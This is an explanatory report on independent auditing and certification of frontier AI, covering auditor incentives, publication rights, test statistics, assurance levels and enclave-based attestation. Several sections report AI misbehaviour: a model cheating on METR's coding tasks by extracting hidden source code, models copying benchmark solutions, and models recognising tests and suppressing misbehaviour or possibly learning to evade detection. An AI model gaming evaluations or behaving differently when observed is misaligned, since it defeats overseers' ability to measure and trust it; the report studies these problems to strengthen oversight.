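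Two features of the Gujarat system, random assignment and repeat visits, would be hard to copy in AI. Random assignment requires several assessors who can do the same job, but METR and Apollo Research are small and specialise in different things. Brundage and colleagues estimate that METR has 21 to 50 staff and Apollo 15 to 20. The repeat visits worked because a technician could measure the same chimney again. A second AI assessor can re-run a test of how often a model refuses dangerous requests, but would find it much harder to check a judgement that training gave the model no incentive to deceive.

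### Bond ratings and web seals

Bond ratings offer a case in which the same assessor switched from one payer to another. A rating agency such as Standard & Poor's (S&P) judges how likely a borrower is to repay. Until 1974, S&P charged the investors who used its ratings. It then switched to charging the companies that issued the bonds, as its rival Moody's already did.

*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared S&P's and Moody's ratings of the same corporate bonds, about 800 of them issued between 1971 and 1978. Using Moody's as a benchmark removes much of the effect of a recession or a change in the quality of borrowers, since these would affect both agencies' ratings. Before S&P switched to charging issuers, its ratings were lower than Moody's on average. After the switch, they rose until the two no longer differed.

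The rise was confined to bonds where S&P had the most to gain from pleasing the issuer, because expected fees were high or credit quality was low. If S&P had only changed its methods or got better information from issuers, the rise should probably have been more widespread. The comparison does not establish which of S&P's two sets of ratings was more accurate, but it does show that a firm with a valuable reputation for independence became more generous to issuers once they started paying it.

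Web seals are closer to the safety certificates that AI companies might buy. TRUSTe sold websites a seal to show that they respected visitors' privacy. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications and Search Results* (Edelman, 2011) compared certified sites with about half a million popular sites, using a security company's tests for spam, spyware and similar abuses. Edelman rated 5.4% of the certified sites untrustworthy, against 2.5% of the others. The difference remained when he compared only complex commercial sites.

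A careless check can produce this result without making any site worse. Reputable sites gain little from a seal because visitors already trust them. Dubious sites gain a lot, so they are keener to apply, and a lax certifier sells them the seal when a strict one would turn them away. Visitors would have done better to treat the TRUSTe seal as a mild warning than as reassurance.

TRUSTe's later record is consistent with lax checking. In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that between 2006 and 2013 the company had skipped more than 1,000 of the annual reviews it had promised. TRUSTe settled for $200,000.

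TRUSTe was still a nonprofit when Edelman collected his data in 2006, so nonprofit status evidently didn't protect it from the pressures of selling certificates to the sites it certified. This matters for AI because several of the main evaluators are nonprofits. But Edelman also found that sites with the BBBOnLine seal, which applicants paid for too, were slightly more trustworthy than average, so payment by the applicant does not always ruin a certificate. His data on TRUSTe also concern ordinary spam and spyware, which are not quite the same as the privacy practices the seal vouched for.

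### Why a good auditor may stop looking

Removing the auditor's financial ties to the company may not be enough, because the auditor can still save effort by not inspecting. Economists study this problem with an inspection game, in which a company chooses whether to follow a safety rule or save money by ignoring it, and an auditor chooses whether to inspect. If the company always followed the rule, inspections would find nothing and the auditor would stop making them, so the company would no longer have a reason to follow the rule. In equilibrium, the company therefore breaks the rule some of the time and the auditor inspects some of the time, each just often enough that the other gains nothing by changing its behaviour.

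Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, work out the two rates for a training setup in which one language model answers questions and another checks it. The algebra carries over to a company and its auditor:

compliance rate = (R − c) / (R + F)

inspection rate = g / D

R is the auditor's reward for catching a violation, c is the cost of an inspection, and F is what the auditor loses by wrongly challenging a company that complied. g is the company's gain from ignoring the rule, and D is how much worse off the company is if caught than if it passes.

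The first formula doesn't include the company's gains or penalties. Suppose R is 10, c is 2 and F is 0, so the company complies 80% of the time. If g is 1 and D is 4, the auditor inspects 25% of the time. If a heavier fine doubles D to 8, the auditor responds by inspecting half as often, 12.5% of the time, so compliance stays at 80%. Doubling the auditor's reward, R, to 20 raises compliance to 90%.

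An auditor that the company hires and can dismiss may lose money by catching a violation. If the reward for catching one (R) is smaller than the cost of an inspection (c), inspecting isn't worthwhile, and the only equilibrium has no inspections and no compliance. A large penalty for wrongly challenging a company (F) also reduces compliance. In the example, compliance falls from 80% to 40% if the assessor loses 10 for each wrong challenge, perhaps because the company sues or withdraws access.

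These results assume that both sides know the payoffs and respond only to them. But auditors also have professional pride, and a law can require them to inspect. Agarwal and colleagues also note that the equilibrium is generally not stable, so behaviour could swing between lax and strict periods. They propose adjusting the rewards as behaviour changes.

*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) applies similar reasoning to a proposed regulatory market for AI, in which the government sets safety targets and AI companies pay private regulators to check whether the targets have been met. The paper uses evolutionary game theory, in which companies and regulators tend to copy whatever has earned others the most, to compare two ways for the government to reward the regulators.

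Under a bounty scheme, a regulator earns a reward only for catching unsafe behaviour. Companies learn which regulators are thorough and behave well when they face one, so a thorough regulator catches nobody. If thorough checking costs 3 and the bounty is 10, that regulator never collects the bounty and loses 3. A careless regulator also catches nobody, even though its clients cut corners, but it loses nothing. Other regulators copy the careless one, and thorough checking disappears.

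Bova and colleagues recommend "vigilant incentives", under which the government pays the regulator unless it discovers that the regulator missed unsafe behaviour. With a payment of 10, a thorough regulator earns 7. A careless one earns 10 if the government doesn't discover its mistakes and nothing if it does, so thoroughness pays better when the chance of discovery is above 30%.

That condition could be hard to meet in AI. If the government rechecked only 20% of cases, as the Gujarat technicians did, the payment would have to exceed 15 to make thoroughness worthwhile, even if every recheck found the truth. If an assessor missed a rare danger, such as a model that would help attack a power station, years might pass before anyone found out.

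### Who else could pay

Philanthropy and payments from frontier developers fund most AI assessment organisations. In an appendix to *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues discuss other sources of money, including insurers, a regulator's pool, an industry levy and large customers in high-stakes sectors. They think payment by insurers or regulators deserves particular attention, but they recommend no model because there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work. The Gujarat study is one of the few direct tests of an alternative.

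| Who pays | Who would probably choose the assessor | What might make the assessor lenient |
|---|---|---|
| The company assessed | The company | Fear of losing the next contract |
| An insurer | The insurer | The insurer's wish to keep a large client |
| All developers, through a levy | An industry body or independent entity | Developers' influence over that body |
| A regulator's pool | The regulator | Political pressure on the regulator |
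| Donors | The assessor, if the company agrees | Fear of losing access |

**Payment by the company** is the easiest to arrange, since the company has the money and wants the certificate. The main danger is "rubber stamping", which Brundage and colleagues say happened in financial auditing before the 2008 crisis. They propose limiting it with standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, disclosure of financial ties, and a waiting period for people who move between auditors and AI companies. The evidence from Gujarat and S&P suggests that these rules would have to counter a strong incentive for auditors to please the companies that pay them.

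An insurer has its own reason to want an accurate assessment, because it pays out if an unsafe company passes. But it has no such reason to pay for checks on harms its policy doesn't cover.

**A levy** would collect money from every developer, so no assessor would depend on one client. It need not be large, since $15 million a year from each of five developers would exceed the $71 million of commitments that METR reported. But if the developers ran the body that spent the money, they could still favour lenient assessors.

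**A regulator's pool** resembles the Gujarat system most closely. A regulator can assign the assessor, order repeat tests and punish the company, none of which a private fund can do alone. The regulator needs legal powers and enough technical staff to judge the results, and a government that wanted its AI industry to grow quickly could withhold both.

When customers pay for audits, each would prefer that another customer pay. If one bank audits a model, for example, every other bank that uses the model benefits.

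An assessor can remain dependent on developers even when it charges them no fee. METR accepts no compensation for its assessments, according to its *Featured Research*, but Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have provided it with access and tokens (units of model use). Developers take part voluntarily and can refuse access to their next model, which Brundage and colleagues say may put implicit pressure on assessors to avoid unwelcome findings. One LessWrong commenter raised the same concern about the Hugging Face investigation, arguing that METR's future access and free tokens depended entirely on OpenAI's goodwill.

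The commenter went too far in concluding that nobody should call the report independent. METR's team took no fee, published a detailed account of a serious failure at OpenAI, and described the limits of its access. But the report mainly covered one week of activity, and the team could not query the model behind most of the attack, which OpenAI had also withdrawn from its own researchers. Another investigator might have found more, but OpenAI controlled whether there would be another investigation.

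Donors can have their own interests. AVERI's funders include the AI Underwriting Company, which writes standards that auditors could check, as well as current and former employees of frontier developers. AVERI says none of these employees are executives.

### Who decides what the public reads

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed outside evaluators, which seemed to settle much of this. The idea came from an essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* describes Anthropic's October agreement with METR as putting the idea into practice.

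Negotiations over the details were less smooth. Both companies sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they worried about leaks of trade secrets, Reuters reported in October. Protecting those secrets often conflicts with judging risk, because reviewers may need to know how a company trains its models. The day before Anthropic announced its terms, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, let evaluators publish promptly, and disclose redactions and limits on access. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had recently become more flexible.

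Anthropic's eventual terms for METR are at the top level of a three-level system. Evaluators at the middle level get less access but have similar publication rights. Those at the lowest level, including SecureBio, need Anthropic's permission to publish.

The lowest level is hard to defend as independent evaluation under Anthropic's own criteria. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic said evaluators of frontier models need expertise, economic and operational independence, sufficient access, and freedom to publish without prior restrictions. SecureBio lacks that freedom, though Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and publication rights after its current review.

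Anthropic compared its scheme to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks in the United States, gets most of its money from charges on those banks. The banks therefore pay for their examiners, but they don't hire them, set their terms or decide when they leave. Anthropic's scheme differs because the company hires its examiners and sets their terms, and it may also decide when they leave.

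Even in banking, firms had some choice of supervisor. In 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide changed its legal status to move from the Comptroller to the Office of Thrift Supervision, which many regarded as more lenient. Congress abolished that office after the financial crisis.

The right to publish is also less useful if a company can redact the evidence. METR investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research and concluded that capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate. It disclosed that Anthropic had redacted some of the findings that most influenced METR's conclusions about risk. thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the redactions included an analysis of possible bottlenecks, which would help readers judge how long the acceleration might last. In the Hugging Face report, by contrast, METR said that the text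 noted every OpenAI redaction that was important to METR's conclusions.

METR can report that important evidence is missing, which warns readers to be cautious, but they still can't tell whether the redactions were reasonable. A columnist in the Financial Express suggested that an independent security expert could decide what to withhold, and that the published report could record the reasons and any serious disagreement. The company could correct factual errors but could not delay a finding by disputing its wording. Neither the company nor the assessor would then have the final decision, though someone would have to appoint and pay the expert.

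OpenAI's terms vary between assessors. According to thezvi, its agreement with Apollo Research rules out redactions made simply because a finding is unfavourable and lets Apollo explain how any redactions affect its conclusions. Transluce, which is examining the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, has six weeks and cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. METR had proposed a broad survey of misaligned behaviour, but it can set its own priorities only within one large training run. Three former OpenAI safety researchers said this structure makes it easy for the company to hide what it wants to.

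A short trial is a sensible way for OpenAI to learn how to let outsiders handle dangerous models, and it and Transluce intend to follow the first assessment with a longer one in early 2027. But a company that can decline to renew an agreement has influence over the assessor even if it has given up its veto. Unlike banks, AI companies can still dismiss their examiners after a bad report, which is one argument for the bills that would make embedded evaluators compulsory.

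## Which safety properties can be certified?

Some safety claims could not be certified even by an assessor with unlimited money and time that no developer could dismiss. Such an assessor could confirm in an afternoon that a company has a written policy on dangerous capabilities, but it could not certify that a model will behave well when unobserved, because nobody has found a reliable way to test that.

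### From easy claims to hard ones

The table ranks five kinds of claim from easiest to hardest to check, using the earlier example of a model that might help someone attack a power station.

| Claim | Example | How to check it | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A document exists | The developer has a written rule for withholding dangerous models | Read it | Whether staff follow it |
| A control operates | Staff read every alert about suspected attacks on power grids | Examine logs and interview staff | Whether the control would stop a skilled attacker |
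| A measured failure rate is low | The model answers fewer than 1 in 1,000 hostile requests | Send many requests and count | Whether real requests resemble the tests |
| A dangerous capability is absent | The model can't plan the attack even with its safeguards off | Try hard to make it do so | Whether a better attempt would succeed |
| The model behaves well unobserved | Working inside a grid operator's network, the model never exceeds its instructions | No accepted method | How well behaviour in tests predicts the rest |

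People who depend on the power station care most about the claims near the bottom. The easy claims still have some value, and an assessor can sometimes settle them completely. For example, if a developer releases only a dozen models a year, the assessor can examine every release decision instead of a sample. But a control can operate as described and still be weak. OpenAI was already monitoring its internal agents when testers from METR and Redwood Research found new vulnerabilities in the system.

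Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) argue in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* that a certificate for an AI agent should contain only claims that are feasible to establish with current science. They doubt, for instance, that anyone can put a useful bound on whether an agent will ever violate a safety constraint.

### What a run of clean tests proves

If a model fails a share p of requests, the chance that it passes n independent requests in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate, given earlier as roughly 3 divided by the number of tests, is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%:

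(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If an assessor runs n tests and sees no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 10,000 tests with no failures, the true failure rate could still be 0.03%, or 300 failures in a million uses. Ruling out a rate above one in a million would take about 3 million tests with no failures. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

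The harm determines how bad 300 failures in a million would be. If each failure gives one customer bad advice, an insurer can estimate losses by multiplying the rate by the average claim. If one failure is enough to let an attacker black out a city, the number of attempts matters more. At that rate, an attacker who uses software to send 10,000 requests has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, even if the requests are picked at random.

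The bound also holds only if the tests are independent. Suppose the 10,000 requests are 100 scenarios, each worded 100 ways, and the model treats every wording of a scenario alike. The assessor has then in effect run only 100 tests, and the upper bound is 3%. Grading errors also raise the bound. If the grading software misses one failure in five, the upper bound after a clean run of 10,000 independent tests is 375 failures in a million.

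The number of tests also affects the false-pass rate, and so the value of a certificate. Suppose a standard allows one failure per 1,000 requests, and the assessor passes any system with no failures in 1,000 requests. A system with twice the allowed failure rate would pass 14% of the time, and one with half the allowed rate would be rejected 39% of the time. With 10,000 requests and up to 10 failures permitted, both errors fall to about 1%. But a system 10% over the limit would still pass nearly half the time, so a certifier should state how far over the limit a system must be for the test to reliably reject it.

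### Why absence is harder to show than presence

An assessor can prove that a model can do something by getting it to succeed once, but a thousand attempts may fail only because the assessor wrote poor prompts, lacked the right tools or ran out of time. Repeating the same weak tests narrows the statistical bound but doesn't make them any better at finding a hidden capability.

Evaluators often have little time. NPR reports that SecureBio had four business days to test OpenAI's Astra model before release. According to AEF-1, a standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio reduced the scope of its work. An attacker with access to the released model can keep trying for months, and may get better software in that time.

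A certificate could instead record that a team with a stated skill level, tools and budget failed to elicit the capability. That would be useful if the team had far greater resources than the attackers the buyer is worried about. The team would also need to work with the safeguards lowered, as some outside cyber testers already do.

### When the scoring rule decides the result

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the capabilities of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. METR usually measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

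The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of detected cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
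| Counted as success | over 270 hours | none given |

The middle estimate is so uncertain because discarding the attempts that involved cheating left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. Its upper limit, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

If a government gave a permit discount to models with time horizons below 50 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would qualify easily under the usual rule for scoring cheating but would not qualify under the other two. The choice of rule should depend on the claim being certified. A company that wants to know whether the model can do software work honestly should count cheating as failure. Scoring cheating as zero is misleading when the claim is that the model lacks dangerous skills, because getting around the test's restrictions also takes skill.

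METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded that the model fell short of OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, relying on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. That conclusion may well be right, but it depends partly on evidence from the developer.

Faulty tests can distort a score even when the model doesn't cheat. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommended SWE-bench Pro, a set of coding tasks from real software projects, because problems from an older benchmark had leaked into models' training. Frontier models' pass rate on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks then rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

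OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the replacement benchmark. Software flagged 286 suspicious tasks, which AI agents and human engineers reviewed separately. The agent review, with a researcher making the final judgement, found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark), and the engineers found 249 (34.1%). Some tests rejected correct solutions because they required details missing from the instructions. Others checked so little that incomplete solutions passed, and some instructions were misleading. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

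The size of the distortion depends on which tasks a model passed. A certified score of 80.3% means the model passed 587 tasks and failed 144, which is compatible with solving anywhere from 73% to 100% of the sound tasks. If all 144 failures were among the 200 broken tasks, the model solved all 531 sound ones. If it passed all 200 broken tasks, it solved only 387 sound ones, or 73%.

Overly strict tests make a model look less capable than it is, which would help it pass a check that a dangerous capability is absent. Tests that accept incomplete work have the opposite effect. Test answers can also leak. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' edit histories.

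### When a model can tell that it is being tested

A model that recognises that it is being tested may behave better than it normally would, or hide what it can do. The results are then weaker evidence of how it will behave in ordinary use.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models can recognise tests. They collected 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked each model which kind it was reading. Given a random transcript of each kind, the models rated the evaluation as more test-like between 76% and 89% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing. Among each company's closed models, the newest did best.

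The result shows that models can often recognise a test when asked, but not that they consider the question unprompted or act on the answer. The measurement is also delicate. Li and colleagues found that about 11% of the variation in the models' ratings of real conversations depended on which AI model had produced the conversation. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, warns that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness they measure.

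There is some evidence that recognition changes behaviour. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Differential*, cite experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which covert misbehaviour increased when the researchers suppressed a model's reasoning about its situation, and decreased when they introduced reasoning about being tested. In August, the research group Transluce varied whom a model believed it was talking to while keeping the tasks the same. The effects were small on average, but models answered employees of AI labs more cautiously, according to Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*

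Vishwarupe and colleagues define the evaluation differential as

ED = P_T − P_D

where P_T is the rate of some behaviour in recognisable tests and P_D is the rate in conditions like ordinary use. Suppose a model schemes in 5% of tests, and a certificate requires a rate below 10% in ordinary use. If tests suppress scheming by 20 percentage points, ED is −20 points and the rate in ordinary use is 25%. The model passes the test and breaks the requirement.

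A claim that a model *can* do something still holds despite this problem, because the assessor has seen the model do it. An estimate of how often the model does it becomes less certain. A claim that misbehaviour stays below a limit can be false, as in the example, if the model tends to suppress that behaviour in tests.

An average score doesn't show whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, however many results are included. Suppose one model behaves well in every test it can recognise and badly everywhere else, while another behaves well half the time in both settings. Over an equal mix of the two settings, both score 50%. The assessor has to measure the settings separately, which requires tests that the model can't tell from ordinary use.

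Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need to sample what a model does when it doesn't think anyone is looking. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objected that checking random samples of real use doesn't help anticipate new problems. Both points seem right. Records of real use come too late to support a certificate issued at launch, and they may contain few examples of a rare danger. But they could help an assessor decide whether to renew the certificate.

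A spotless record can be ambiguous. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved fairly openly and that OpenAI caught and reported it, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. METR might worry more if future models misbehaved much less, since those models could have learned to avoid detection. It thinks that without deep access to the company's internal systems, a traditional pre-release test cannot establish whether a model behaves well or hides its misbehavior.

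A developer can sometimes claim that its monitoring would catch a model's misbehaviour in time, which is easier to certify than a claim that the model would never misbehave unobserved. Testers can attack the monitoring as hard as they like without knowing the model's intentions. However, the claim covers only the places where the monitoring runs, and it could fail if the model is better at evasion than the testers.

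### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade an audit by how much the auditor sees and how much it must take on trust. The costs are their rough estimates, and the dates are their January 2026 forecasts.

| Level | Access | What the auditor takes on trust | What it could conclude | Feasible | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks or months with several versions of a system through an API, plus some internal information | Most of what the company says | Testers found no evidence of a given danger in one system | Now | $300,000–$600,000 |
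| AAL-2, moderate | Months, with a partial view of the models' workings, internal records and staff interviews | The sampled areas are typical and the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor | The company's test results hold up, and it followed its release rule | Early to mid-2026, with investment | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years, with the weights, the training data and any process or employee | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | The company has no undisclosed large training runs | Possibly early 2027 | Several million dollars a year |
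| AAL-4, very high | Continuous, with several audit teams, hardware checks and surprise inspections | Nobody has a wholly new way to evade the checks | The company complies, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Possibly late 2027 | Several million dollars a year |

An AAL-1 auditor can spot a glaring gap between a company's policies and its documents, but not between its documents and what staff do. An AAL-2 auditor looks for that second gap in the areas it samples. It repeats some of the company's own tests and checks that the model it examined is the one customers use. Audits at both levels may find honest mistakes but are much less likely to find fraud.

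Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They say AAL-3 is at least very difficult to achieve today and AAL-4 is infeasible. AAL-4 relies on hardware and cryptographic checks that are still immature. Apollo's four-month assessment at OpenAI is long enough for AAL-2 but too narrow in scope.

The levels mainly describe how well an audit guards against the company's errors and lies. They are less informative about what the company doesn't know. An AAL-4 audit might establish that a developer had hidden nothing and still leave both the developer and the auditors unsure how the model would behave when it isn't being observed.

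### Outcomes, processes and safety cases

A certifier can certify outcomes, such as a refusal rate, or processes, such as a rule that senior staff must review test results before a release. Outcomes are closer to what buyers care about, but they are harder to check because the result depends on how the tests are sampled and scored, and on whether the model recognizes that it is being tested. Processes are easier to check, and a certificate for one can cover models that don't exist yet. But a company can follow a good process and still release a dangerous model, because the tests its staff review may miss the danger.

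A safety case combines the two in a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers already write safety cases for other dangerous systems. In the power-station example, a developer might argue that the model refuses 90% of serious attempts to plan an attack, and that monitoring catches 90% of the attempts that get through. If the two safeguards fail independently, 1% of attempts succeed, but if the same trick defeats both, up to 10% could. An assessor who reads the argument knows to test for such a trick, which separate certificates for refusals and monitoring would not reveal.

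Checking a safety case takes judgement, so two competent assessors may disagree about whether it succeeds. A safety case can also become a paperwork exercise. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people aboard died. Its manufacturer had completed a safety case the year before, with an outside company as independent adviser. The official review found that the safety case had missed the dangers that caused the fire, partly because those involved assumed from the start that an aircraft with such a long record was safe. The review also criticised the adviser for approving the work without checking it properly.

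AI developers could make the same mistake, since they write a safety case when they already want to release the model. Under Brundage and colleagues' scheme, an AAL-2 auditor would independently verify most or all of a company's safety case. A flawed case would be less likely to pass, but the auditor would still start from the developer's list of dangers.

### Rewarding what the certificate measures

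Any certificate that earns a valuable credit gives developers a reason to concentrate on whatever it covers. Similarly, if a school pays teachers according to pupils' test scores, teachers may neglect abilities the tests leave out. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed this multitask problem in 1991 and showed that when two tasks compete for the same effort and an employer can measure only one, a fixed wage may work better than a reward for the measured task.

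Suppose a developer has 100 safety engineers, 50 working on refusals and 50 on the security of its internal systems. The protection from each task equals the square root of the number of engineers on it, so each additional engineer adds less. Total protection is √50 + √50 = 14.1. A new credit rewards only refusals, and the developer moves 40 engineers from security to refusals. Protection from refusals rises by 34%, so the developer's certified results improve. But total protection falls by about 11%, to √90 + √10 = 12.6.

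A credit can still help if it leads the developer to hire more engineers. With the same lopsided split, total protection returns to its old level at 125 engineers and rises above it with more. So whether a narrow credit improves safety depends on how much new effort it adds and how much existing effort it only shifts. The loss would be smaller if better refusals also made the internal systems safer.

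The problem is serious in AI because auditors can easily examine what is easiest to assess instead of what is riskiest, as Brundage and colleagues warn. They describe "portfolio blindness", in which an auditor correctly finds that the flagship product is well controlled but never looks at a riskier internal model. They want auditors to cover the whole company, choose their own measures and protect the criteria from gaming. These steps would help, but no audit can measure everything, so there is a case for keeping the credit small when it covers only a small part of the risk.

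### When a certificate should expire

A certificate for an AI system can go out of date without any change to the model. The developer might give the model a new tool, loosen a filter or send some users' requests to a different version. If each monthly update has a 5% chance of changing the system's behaviour enough to matter, a certificate has a 54% chance of still holding after a year.

Brundage and colleagues propose "live certification". The certificate specifies the model version, safety settings and means of access it covers, and the certifier flags or downgrades it if any of them changes materially. Automated tests would run continuously on the parts that change fastest. A new model or a serious incident would prompt a fresh review, while checking the company's governance once or twice a year could be enough.

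Nobody has agreed on how large a change should trigger recertification. If the threshold is too low, developers may delay useful updates, including security fixes, to avoid paying for another assessment. If it is too high, a series of small updates could turn the certified system into a quite different one without triggering recertification. A certifier could avoid the second problem by comparing each new version with the one it originally tested instead of the previous version.

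Some claims are easier to retest than others. A computer can resend the same 10,000 requests overnight, though the developer may have trained the model on similar ones since the first test. A months-long investigation of a model's behaviour would be impractical to repeat after every update. Agents also accumulate memory and experience as they work, so Chan and colleagues suggest that claims about an agent's future behaviour could become outdated as it operates, even if its developer doesn't change it.

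### What a partial certificate is worth

If nobody can certify the most important properties, certifying the others might do harm by making people feel safer than they are. Chan and colleagues raise this danger themselves. Buyers may see the word "certified" and never read what the certificate covers.

Even so, withholding all certificates until someone can test unobserved behaviour would waste useful evidence. Conrad Stosz, Transluce's head of governance, told NPR that evaluation results are among the industry's best evidence about the safety of its models. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, who stressed how hard it is to apply results outside the tests, thinks there is now fairly strong evidence that current AIs don't game their tasks in pursuit of very long-term goals. That evidence makes one serious danger less likely for now, though it doesn't show that the models are safe in general.

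A useful certificate for the power-station claim might state that a named version of the model, with named safeguards, refused all of 10,000 requests drawn from a described set. Its failure rate on such requests is then probably below 0.03%. The certificate would also state how the assessor scored ambiguous answers, whether the model showed signs of recognising the test, which changes would invalidate the certificate, and that the assessor did not examine internal models or attacks outside the set.

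With its GPT-5.6 Sol results, METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight, because OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that relied on confidential information. METR also thought the exercise was a valuable trial of how outside evaluation could work.

The field still lacks common standards, which would make such statements easier to compare. In October, the AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) set out plans to work with developers on best practice that could later inform formal standards.

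A narrow certificate is most useful to someone whose risk is equally narrow. An insurer that covers only leaks of customer data could give a discount for verified access controls without knowing whether the model can plan an attack. One that covers damage from cyberattacks could use a certified refusal rate, but it would also have to estimate how many people will try to misuse the model and how skilled they are.

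## What can hardware and cryptography attest?

To rely on the power-station certificate, an insurer has to believe that the assessor tested the named version of the model, used the described set of requests and reported the true number of refusals. Special hardware and cryptographic proofs can establish much of this without relying on the assessor's word. They can also resolve a conflict over secrecy. A developer won't hand over the weights of an expensive model, and an assessor doesn't want to send secret test requests through the developer's API, because they could end up in the next model's training data. Trask, Messing and colleagues know of no outside evaluator that has received a frontier model's weights in order to keep a test secret (*Double Blind Evals*, 2026).

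### A sealed processor that signs its results

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a sealed part of a processor whose contents even the machine's owner can't read. It relies on hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from files. Changing one character of a file changes its hash. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a safety test that runs inside an enclave:

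1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip and publishes a certificate that lets anyone recognise the chip's signature.
2. The enclave starts, hashes the software it has loaded and signs the hash. The developer and the assessor each compare this with the hash of software they have inspected, so they know which program will handle their secrets.
3. The developer sends in the model and the assessor sends in the test, both encrypted so that only the enclave can open them.
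4. The enclave hashes the model, the test code and the test questions. It then runs the test and signs a statement containing the hashes and the score.
5. The signed statement goes into a public log.

Anyone can then check that a model with a given fingerprint got this score on a test with its own fingerprint, without seeing the model or the test.

Schnabl and colleagues' prototype ran on ordinary processors (CPUs) at Amazon and tested Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, compressed to fit the enclave's memory. The enclave processed 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on a graphics chip (GPU). The enclave run cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the GPU's $0.12. Most of that gap comes from using a CPU, since the enclave itself only about doubled the cost. At these rates, a test of 10,000 requests averaging 200 tokens each would take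 one machine nearly 13 days and cost about $116.

GPU enclaves should remove most of the delay. In November 2026, Trask and colleagues, including staff from Google and AVERI, described a pilot on a single Nvidia H100 GPU. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small proprietary Google model, on secret prompts from the AILuminate safety benchmark, which no model had been given in this form. AVERI's staff graded the answers. The team puts the computing overhead below 5%, a figure that comes from Nvidia rather than the pilot. The pilot was a big advance on a 2024 trial with Anthropic and Britain's AISI, which ran the tiny GPT-2 on a sample of five questions.

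Frontier models are too large for one GPU. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), as of April, GPU enclaves could not yet span several GPUs, so they suited small, bounded checks. Trask and colleagues list larger clusters as their next milestone.

### What the signature leaves open

An enclave will sign a test score even if the test is bad, for example because the requests are too easy or the model detects that it is being tested. The signature also covers only the model that was loaded into the enclave. Schnabl and colleagues' compressed Llama answered 51.4% of general-knowledge questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for the full version. Their system can prove that the compressed model came from the full one, but not that both would refuse the same requests.

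Readers also have to trust the hardware. If the chip's secret key leaks, an attacker can forge signatures. Researchers have also repeatedly found ways to attack enclaves through their memory or by observing their side effects. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on chips from several manufacturers, so that readers can choose which signature to trust. But an attacker could then steal the model or the test by breaking any one of those chips.

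The Google pilot shows how hard it is to remove the need for trust. AVERI, the assessor, was supposed to be able to inspect all the code that would handle its prompts, or at least confirm that hidden parts could not send data out. Gemini's software used too many proprietary components for this, and AVERI accepted the set-up anyway. Google's own services also signed and checked the enclave's statement, so AVERI had to rely partly on the company it was meant to be protected against.

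### Whether customers get the audited model

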